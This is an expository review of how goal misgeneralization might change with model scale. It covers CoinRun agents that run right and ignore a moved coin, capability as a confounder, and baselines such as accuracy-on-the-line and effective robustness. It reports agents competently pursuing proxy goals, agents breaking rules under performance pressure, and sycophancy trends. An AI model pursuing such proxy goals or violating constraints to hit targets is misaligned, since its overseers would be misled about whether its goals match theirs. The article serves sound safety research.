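# Accuracy on the line and effective robustness as a baseline for how goal misgeneralization changes with model scale

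## Wrong goals, failed skills and the confounding effect of capability

A machine-learning model learns from one set of data and is then used on another. The new data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. For a classifier trained on daytime photographs, new daytime photographs are in-distribution and photographs taken at night are out-of-distribution. The same terms apply to systems that learn by acting, with training environments in place of training data. Researchers call a change from one distribution to another a distribution shift, and most models do worse after one.

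Most research on distribution shift measures only how often models make errors. A smaller body of work, which grew out of AI safety research, studies goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent out-of-distribution but pursues a goal that fitted its training and differs from the intended one. Safety researchers worry about this failure because a capable system with a wrong goal can do more damage than one that merely breaks down. Whether the problem shrinks as models grow therefore matters in practice, but it is hard to determine because larger models tend to get better at most things at once.

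### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can run an ID test by training agents on some levels and testing them on others of the same kind.

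Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an OOD test by moving the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn reward. The coin sat against the wall at the right-hand end of every training level, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The trained agents still made their way competently to the end of the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin. This held across ten training runs, each with a different random starting point (seed).

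In the training levels, going to the coin and going right are the same behaviour. Going right is a proxy, meaning a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it under shift. The reward did not favour either goal, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned the proxy because it was easier to learn. They also tested whether the proxy was "move right" or "move to the wall". When they made the end wall permeable, the agent kept running through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. When they put the coin at a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

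Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment over 50,000 test levels, and the standard agent collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A coin often lies on the way to the right, so an agent can hit it by accident. To account for this, they also ran a crude script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. The script got the coin 55.50% of the time. They think the 3.63-percentage-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

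Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reached the same interpretation using a different test. They made the coin invisible and found that the agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues used their own baseline and found slightly less goal misgeneralization than an agent that couldn't see the coin would show, so the coin may have had a small effect on the agent's path. All three teams needed a comparison to interpret the raw score.

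### Two ways to fail

The opposite case is capability misgeneralization, in which the system's skill breaks down out of distribution and it doesn't competently pursue any goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it smoothly past all the obstacles, collects repeated penalties and scores far below what random movement would earn.

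Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of the distinction. Call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of R in the new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward R′, its behavioural objective. To pin down "appearing to optimize", they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did in an episode:

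P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d), summed over possible devices d

A "device" here is a policy that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal. When the test reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal if its behavior is, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device, and its skill has failed if the reverse is true. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with scripted movements. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route, the probability was 0.0674. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge goal-directedness by simpler means.

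Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system and add the condition that the model must be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of further training, would make it do the task well. If the model lacks that capability, they call the failure a capability failure, whatever the behaviour looks like. They also define goals by behaviour. A model has a goal in a setting if its behaviour there amounts to performing the task well, so nobody has to find a desire or a representation of the goal inside the network. They call their definition of capability provisional, and it is loose because it doesn't specify how much tuning counts as "a little". The condition still matters a great deal when comparing models of different sizes, since a large model may meet it where a small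 one does not.

The CoinRun agent probably meets it, at least in part. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for another 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original amount, on levels with moved coins, using a reward inferred by their proprietary method. The agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, so it seems to have needed little further training to show that much of the skill.

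According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. The training environments must vary enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but not afterwards. The first precondition ties goal misgeneralization to capability. An agent that has only memorized a few button sequences cannot misgeneralize a goal, because it fails as soon as the environment changes.

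### Why a raw trend is ambiguous

A scale trend is how a score changes as models grow in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), training data or computation. Among behaviours that matter to safety, some improve with scale, some worsen and some show no clear trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveys the published trends by type of risk. It reports that larger language models are more sycophantic and give better calibrated probability estimates, while resistance to jailbreaks shows no correlation with size within several model families. Most of these comparisons use only two to five model sizes. The survey has no category for goal misgeneralization.

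Even a single test can give opposite answers about whether larger models are safer, depending on the model family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules when pressured to hit a performance target. In the gpt-oss family, the 120-billion-parameter model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of the cases where the 20-billion-parameter model was safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%.

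Even a clean, steady trend would not show what had changed in the behaviour, which is a more basic problem than disagreement between trends. Suppose that larger models collect the moved coin more often. They may have learned to go for coins, or they may equally be heading right as before and dying less often on the way.

For example, suppose a small agent and a large agent both run to the right regardless of where the coin is, and their path crosses the coin in 60% of levels. The small agent gets through the obstacles 70% of the time and the large one 95% of the time. Assume that an agent that fails does so before it reaches the coin. The small agent then collects the coin in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of levels and the large one in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. A chart of coins collected against model size would show a clear improvement, even though both agents have the same goal.

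Langosco and colleagues count goal misgeneralization by how often an agent reaches the end of the level without the coin. Of the same two agents, the small one does so in 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% of levels and the large one in 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. By this measure the problem gets worse with size, again with no change in the goal. Extra skill raises both this failure rate and the previous score, for which higher is better.

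In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a system that plans using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the world model should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the model of good outcomes is systematically wrong, the same improvement can increase goal misgeneralization, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the same warning about training techniques that make skills more robust without changing goals.

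So capability is a statistical confounder, because it changes with model size and affects the score independently of the model's goals. Whether it raises or lowers the score depends on which score is used. Parameter count does not solve the problem. As Canale notes, it is an ambiguous measure of capability, because what a model can do also depends on how much data it was trained on.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that differs from one attempt to the next. As models in the Qwen3 family grew, their total error fell. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A consistent wrong answer to an exam question is very different from a wrong goal in the sense used here, and the split does not correct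 for capability. But the result shows that a fall in total error can hide opposite changes in the mix of bias and variance on easy and hard questions.

### A question left open

Shah and colleagues knew that their examples could not settle how goal misgeneralization develops. Many were deliberately built to display the problem, so they reveal little about how likely it is in practice. The researchers listed "studying how goal misgeneralization changes with scale" among the work they hoped to see. They also remarked that greater scale often helps with robustness in general. That is a reason to expect some improvement, but robustness in general also covers failures of skill, which scale would be expected to reduce.

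Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) made a first observation of how goal misgeneralization changes with scale in *STEVE-1*, where they trained an agent to follow written and video instructions in Minecraft. One of its most common mistakes was to overgeneralize. For example, when shown a video of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. Lifshitz and colleagues link this to goal misgeneralization and report that the tendency "decreases with scale". In their example, the instruction is to look up and punch a tree to get a wooden log. A version trained on less data often looked into the air and punched nothing, whereas a version trained on more data first walked to a nearby tree.

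This is the closest thing to a direct answer in the early literature, but it is limited evidence. In the example, the amount of training data varied, not the model size. Lifshitz and colleagues also used a single model size, 248 million parameters, in their scaling experiments because they lacked computing power. Skill also rose with the amount of data. The agent's collection of logs and dirt stayed roughly level up to 60 million frames of gameplay and then improved rapidly. An agent that punches the air may have learned the wrong goal (look up and punch), or it may just be bad at finding trees. In the second case, the failure is one of capability and the improvement is not evidence about goals. Lifshitz and colleagues offer the remark as an impression from watching the agent, without counts, and call for closer measurement.

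Progress toward that measurement has been slow. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds a single weak positive result on goal misgeneralization, describes the property as poorly defined and recommends that future work control for confounders. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) write that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how agents generalize from their training history. Their experiments separately record episodes in which an agent reaches neither of two objects, which helps distinguish failed skills from wrong goals, but they vary the sequence of training goals rather than model scale.

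In CoinRun, the crude script provided a baseline by showing what an agent that ignored the coin would score, and 59% no longer looked like success. A trend across model sizes needs a baseline that changes with capability, namely how well a model of a given skill would be expected to do if its goals were no better than those of its peers. Research on image classifiers has such a baseline for accuracy, since a model's OOD accuracy is often close to a linear function of its ID accuracy once both are suitably rescaled. It is still an open question what baseline a trend should be compared with before it counts as evidence of better goals.

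## How accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

The finding that OOD accuracy tracks ID accuracy came out of a check on benchmark scores. By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that newer models owed part of their high scores to design choices tuned to those particular images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The benchmarks were CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a larger and far more varied set of photographs). They took new images from the same sources as the originals, followed the original labelling instructions and ran existing models on both the old and new images.

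Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have suffered most, since they had the most opportunity to benefit from it. In fact the more accurate, later models tended to lose less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies (in per cent) lay close to a straight line:

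new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

Both slopes are above 1, so each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. ResNet-152, a widely used neural network, scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images. The formula predicts a score of 66.7% on the new images, and the network scored 67.0%.

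Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in how people selected them. To see how much selection matters, they assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of photographs. For one version they chose the images that human workers had most often picked as examples of their class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. For another they matched the rate at which workers picked the original images, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower. The choice of images shifted the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy, but the models lay near a line in every version, so a model's score on the original images still predicted its score on the new ones.

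### One point per model

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this pattern holds in *Accuracy on the Line*, and researchers now call the pattern by the paper's title. They trained many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture (the layout of the network), the training method, the random seed and the amount of data. They tested each model on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a second one. They then plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from classical methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks.

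After both axes are rescaled, the points often fall almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built for CIFAR-10, and 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-V2, its ImageNet counterpart. It was 0.984 for 162 models on FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images in which the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. A model's OOD score on FMoW-WILDS is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. This shift comes from a real application, so the pattern also occurs outside rebuilt benchmarks. It doesn't hold for every shift, though. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, for example, models with the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies.

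Older theory gave little reason to expect such regularity. Its standard results have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where acc_D(f) is the accuracy of model f on distribution D, and d measures how far apart the two distributions are. This only keeps the two accuracies within a certain distance of each other. If the distributions differ a lot, the bound allows two models with equal ID accuracy to end up far apart on the new data. Miller and colleagues found a narrow line instead, usually well below the diagonal on which ID and OOD accuracy would be equal.

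### The probit transform

Accuracies must lie between 0% and 100%, so a straight line can fit them only over a limited range. For example, the CIFAR-10 formula above predicts a negative accuracy on the new images for a model with 40% accuracy on the old ones. Miller and colleagues avoid this by rescaling both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z.

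On the probit scale, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A gain of five percentage points is a step of 0.13 when accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but 0.77 when it rises from 94% to 99%. This makes sense for accuracies, since the second gain removes five-sixths of the remaining errors.

Four of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested show the effect:

| Model | Old images | New images | Probit, old | Probit, new |
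|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | −0.383 | −0.703 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.164 | −0.151 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.782 | 0.440 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.950 | 0.589 |

A line through the probit values of AlexNet and PNASNet has a slope of 0.941 and an intercept of −0.305. Its predictions, converted back to percentages, are 66.7% for ResNet-152 and 25.3% for Fisher vectors, a method that predates modern neural networks. A line through the raw accuracies of the same two models predicts 67.3% and 21.1%. Both lines predict ResNet-152's accuracy well because it lies between AlexNet and PNASNet. Fisher vectors are far outside that range, and the probit line misses their accuracy by about 1 point, compared with 3 for the raw line.

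The gain is similar for the whole set of 66 ImageNet models. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) found that the largest error of the fit fell from 4.4 points on the raw scale to 1.0 on the probit scale. But the probit scale is a convenient choice rather than a law, because two joined line segments fitted the raw accuracies almost as well, and the closely related logit transform, log(p/(1 − p)), also works.

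### Moving along the line

Miller and colleagues also varied one factor at a time, using CIFAR-10 and another reproduction of its test set, CIFAR-10.2. They changed model size, regularization (methods that discourage overfitting) and the training algorithm. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the data. The linear fit had an R² of 0.99 in each case. Models that are small, partly trained or trained on less data have lower ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy is lower by about as much as the line predicts. The same held for four other shifts, including the satellite images.

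These changes move a model along the line, not off it, so scale itself adds robustness only if larger models lie above the line. Researchers call a model's vertical distance above the line its effective robustness.

Adding a different kind of training data can affect models differently from adding more of the same kind. Miller and colleagues took models already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on each task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these models were more accurate but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in unfamiliar places, they formed a separate line. Miller and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet has more varied camera angles than the wildlife training set.

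### Why the points form a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which they present as an illustration and not as the true cause. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation w, the model's average accuracy is

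accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(w² + 1))

Its probit is therefore (s − m)/√(w² + 1), which is a linear function of s. On a second test set, m and w are different, but the probit accuracy is still a linear function of s. The two probit accuracies are therefore linearly related, so the models form a line. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), made an even simpler assumption, that the test images are a mixture of an easy and a hard group.

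Miller and colleagues derive the line from a model of the data. The data has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, scattered around the point μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ guesses the class from the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the numbers in x.

The classifier is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity follows a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive gives the ID accuracy, so

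Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the distribution shift. The class centre becomes μ′ = αμ + βΔ and the spread becomes σ′ = γσ. Here α stretches or shrinks the distance between the classes, γ changes the noise, and β sets the size of a push in a random direction Δ of length 1. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ, and that slope is the same for every classifier. Only the second term can push a classifier off the line. Its last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When two directions are independent and the space has many dimensions, they are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so the cosine is close to zero. The theorem makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation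 from the line is at most

(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

and it therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Miller and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000. The slope is 0.7, so a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy (probit 1) should reach about 75.8% on the shifted data (probit 0.7). If σ is 1, the deviation from the line stays below 0.0043 on the probit scale with 95% probability. With 100 dimensions, the same bound would be 0.14, which is large enough to obscure the linear trend. In the simulation, linear classifiers behaved as predicted. Nearest neighbours, a non-linear method that the theorem doesn't cover, followed the same trend.

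Mania and Sra start from the overlap between models' errors, which researchers can measure, instead of from bell curves. They look at how often a weaker model is right about an image that a stronger one gets wrong. If models with 60% and 70% accuracy erred independently, this would happen for 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of images. Among the 66 ImageNet models, it happened for less than 9% of images in every pair and less than 5% in most pairs, so the stronger models got right most of what the weaker ones did, plus some more.

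To see why this produces a line, suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets everything right that the weaker ones do. The second model gets an additional 10% of the images right, and the third gets another 10%. If each of these two groups of images makes up only 8% of the new distribution, the middle model's accuracy is still exactly halfway between the other two. The line bends only if the shift changes one group's share much more than the other's. Mania and Sra therefore add a second condition, which limits how much the probability of each such group may change. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the probability of a group changed from p to between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008.

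Neither overlapping errors nor a limited shift is enough alone to keep models' accuracies close to a line. If errors overlap but the shift is unrestricted, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on familiar data can become 50%, 90% and 90% on new data, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. If errors are independent and the shift is no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the middle model can fall 16.3 points below the line. If each model correctly classified every example that the weaker models did, the same shift could move the middle model at most 5.5 points off the line.

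Tests for goal misgeneralization strain all of these assumptions. A single skill score cannot describe two agents that are equally good at getting past obstacles but head for different places. The shift also depends on what the agents learned, since Langosco and colleagues chose it to separate the coin from its proxy. Mania and Sra's second condition would also fail. In training, an agent that seeks the coin almost never succeeds where an equally skilled agent that runs to the right fails, but once the coin moves, it often does. A linear relationship may still hold for goals, but researchers would have to test for it.

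### Language models

Mania and Sra left open whether models make such similar errors because of their training data, the type of model or something else. Researchers can now test this with language models by training the same architecture on different text.

The original pattern does appear in language tasks. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman et al., 2022) tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the OOD tests were 15 other question sets on material such as product reviews, medical articles and school exams. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD (fine-tuning is further training on a specific task) followed a single trend, whatever their architecture. In the two model families where the paper isolated the effect of size, size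 was not strongly correlated with distance from the trend.

How a model learned the task mattered more. Models that answered without training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, lay on a clearly higher line than fine-tuned models. The best model prompted with a few examples did about as well on the unfamiliar questions as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD. In a comparison across sizes, an effect of training method could therefore look like an effect of size if the small models were fine-tuned and the large ones only prompted.

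For language models in general, researchers often compare losses instead of accuracies. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, some of them mostly English and one entirely computer code. They found that a model's loss on its training distribution predicts its loss on other data through a shifted power law:

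L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss on the training dataset and L₁ is the loss on the other dataset. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values that L₀ and L₁ could reach through training on the first dataset, and K and κ are numbers fitted to the results. The relation is a straight line if κ is 1, and it was close to straight for many pairs of datasets. From English text to code, the curve flattened, so further progress on English brought smaller and smaller gains on code. For multiple-choice tasks, the curve often bent the other way. A baseline for language models may therefore need to be curved even after suitable rescaling.

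In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the position of these curves. They changed one part of the training setup at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the results fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) in total.

| What they changed | Range | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
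| Training data | Three main text collections | Substantial |
| Tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens) | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Transformers (Llama, GPT) and the rather different Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length (how much text the model reads at once) | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
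| Optimizer settings | Learning rates, schedules and weight decay | Negligible |

In their figures, a Llama model trained on the web collection C4 and one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had the same average loss of 3.58 on general text. On a set of benchmark tasks, their losses were 4.78 and 4.04. A Mamba model trained on C4 nearly matched its Llama counterpart, with a loss of 3.61 on general text and 4.75 on the tasks. The two architectures differed more when trained on FineWeb-Edu, by 0.16 on the tasks, but changing the data had a much larger effect.

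The negligible effect of size is the most useful result for a study of scale. If larger and smaller models learn from the same data, they should lie on the same curve, so a departure from it may reflect an effect of size. If the larger models also had different data, as often happens between generations of commercial models, the data alone could explain a departure. The evidence on size is limited because the main models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had only about 420 million parameters. They also found that some publicly available models lay off their curves. They suspect this is due to a difference in how those models represent words at input and output, but they didn't test it.

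Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at the level of single tokens. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, they trained models on identical data with six optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters. After enough training, changing the optimizer raised or lowered the loss by nearly the same amount for every token. Moderate changes of architecture had a similarly even effect, but data from a different source could change which tokens were relatively hard. A uniform change in loss would also explain a straight line, because if the loss on every token falls by 0.1, the average loss on any set of those tokens also falls by 0.1.

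Some changes to the training data don't move the curve. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for expanding the available data, all fell on a single curve relating benchmark performance to loss on held-out text.

Some changes to the optimizer do alter the relationship between training loss and OOD loss. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that favours updates which help with several data sources at once. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it left the training loss almost unchanged but lowered the OOD loss by 0.012. Although that difference is small, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by 15%. The stability that Mayilvahanan and colleagues observed therefore applies to common training methods, and a new method can break it.

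Performance on agent tasks is a more direct measure of an agent's behaviour than text loss, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) predicts it using about 100 public models. A few underlying capabilities describe the models' results on many benchmarks, and model families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. Simple benchmarks without agent tasks were enough to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. This suggests that a general capability score could replace ID accuracy on the horizontal axis when a model has no clearly defined training task. It does not establish that the same score would predict which goal an agent pursues.

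A model that is more accurate than the line predicts under one distribution shift may well be less accurate than predicted under another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they calculated how far accuracy on each of seven OOD test sets was above or below the value predicted from ID accuracy. For some pairs of test sets, models that were above the prediction on one tended to be above it on the other, but for other pairs the relation was negative. The same pair could give opposite results for different models, and larger models were no more consistent. A test of goals would therefore need several different shifts before doing better than predicted could count as a general property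 of the model.

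## Effective robustness and how it is calculated

To show that a technique makes image classifiers more robust, researchers often report that it raised accuracy on a shifted test set. Because ID and OOD accuracy tend to rise together, the higher score may only reflect a classifier that is more accurate overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness, a model's distance above the line, to separate robustness from general accuracy.

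They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were standard, meaning that their developers trained them only on the usual ImageNet training set and made no special effort to make them robust. Most of the others either used a technique intended to make them robust or had learned from much more data. Most of the conditions were synthetic changes to existing images, such as noise, blur or simulated fog. Seven were natural shifts, which used unaltered images from other sources. Success on synthetic changes only weakly predicted success on natural shifts. For example, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24.

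Accuracy can be a misleading guide to whether training on one kind of altered image will help with another, as a case from Taori and colleagues shows. Gu and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of nearly 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy on images with altered colours. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.5, and they think this is partly because they corrected for standard accuracy and Gu and colleagues did not. Taori and colleagues also tested a model trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 percentage point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but on video it lost 18 points, compared with 19.

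### The baseline and the difference

The calculation starts with a baseline β, a function that gives the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues applied the logit transform to both accuracies and fitted a straight line to the standard models. They left out the models with special treatments or extra data, because those were the ones they wanted to judge. If acc₁(f) is the ID accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) its OOD accuracy, its effective robustness is

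ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

They illustrate the idea with two imaginary models. Model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly better on the new data, but it was so much better on the old data that 76% is disappointing. To put numbers on this, suppose the shift is the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line for it:

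β(x) = logit⁻¹(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896)

The logit of 0.80 is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.789, which converts back to 68.8%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Baseline β | 68.8% | 82.3% |
| Effective robustness ρ | +6.2 points | −6.3 points |

A also has the smaller drop here, but the size of the drop is not a substitute for ρ. An ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy loses 11.2 points under this shift, and one with 90% loses 7.7. A 9-point drop would therefore be smaller than expected for the weaker model and larger than expected for the stronger one.

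Small values of ρ call for some caution because ordinary models don't lie exactly on the line. On ImageNet-V2, the standard networks BN-Inception and Wide ResNet-101-2 had ρ values of +1.0 and −0.87 percentage points. The same ρ also represents a larger difference on the logit scale at high accuracy, since ρ is calculated in percentage points but the line is fitted to logits.

### Why effective robustness is not enough

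Making a model worse can increase its effective robustness. For example, an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy and 68.8% OOD accuracy has a ρ of 0. If we replace half of its answers with random guesses, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 34.4%, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the guesses are almost never right. The baseline OOD accuracy for a model with 40% ID accuracy is 29.7%, so ρ rises to +4.7 points.

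For this reason Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, τ, which compares a treated model f′ with the original model f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

For the guessing model, τ is −34.4 points. It follows from the definitions that

τ(f′) = β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f)) + ρ(f′) − ρ(f)

The β terms give the change in OOD accuracy expected from the change in ID accuracy, and the ρ terms give the change in effective robustness. A treatment is useful if the treated model has both positive ρ and positive τ.

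Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images with small alterations designed to fool it, often fails this test. Taori and colleagues tested such classifiers on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a collection of short video sequences. The ID score is accuracy on one chosen frame from each sequence. For the OOD score, the model must also classify every similar neighbouring frame correctly. The adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, so they were more consistent from frame to frame than their ID accuracy would predict.

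Their average τ, however, was −8.5 points, so the untreated network would have been a better choice for classifying video. This average covers only the models based on ResNet-50, a widely used network, and those models had a lower average ρ of +4.3. If the untreated network was on the line, the loss of ID accuracy must have lowered the expected score by 12.8 points, and effective robustness recovered only 4.3 of them.

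### What rose above the line

On most natural shifts, few models were far from the line, and most robustness treatments made little or no difference. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than the standard training set contains, and even they gained little on ImageNet-V2.

| Model | Additional training data | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
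| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | about +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million images | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | JFT | −0.23 points |

With this gain, EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell by 7.5 points under the shift instead of the expected 8.6. ResNet-101 was also trained on JFT but showed no gain, so the amount of data can't fully explain the difference. Training on random fractions of ImageNet or on fewer of its classes didn't change ρ either, which matches what Miller and colleagues found with subsets of CIFAR-10.

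The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, where ρ reached 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues warned that the additional training data might contain renditions, which would make ImageNet-R more similar to those models' training data than to the standard models'.

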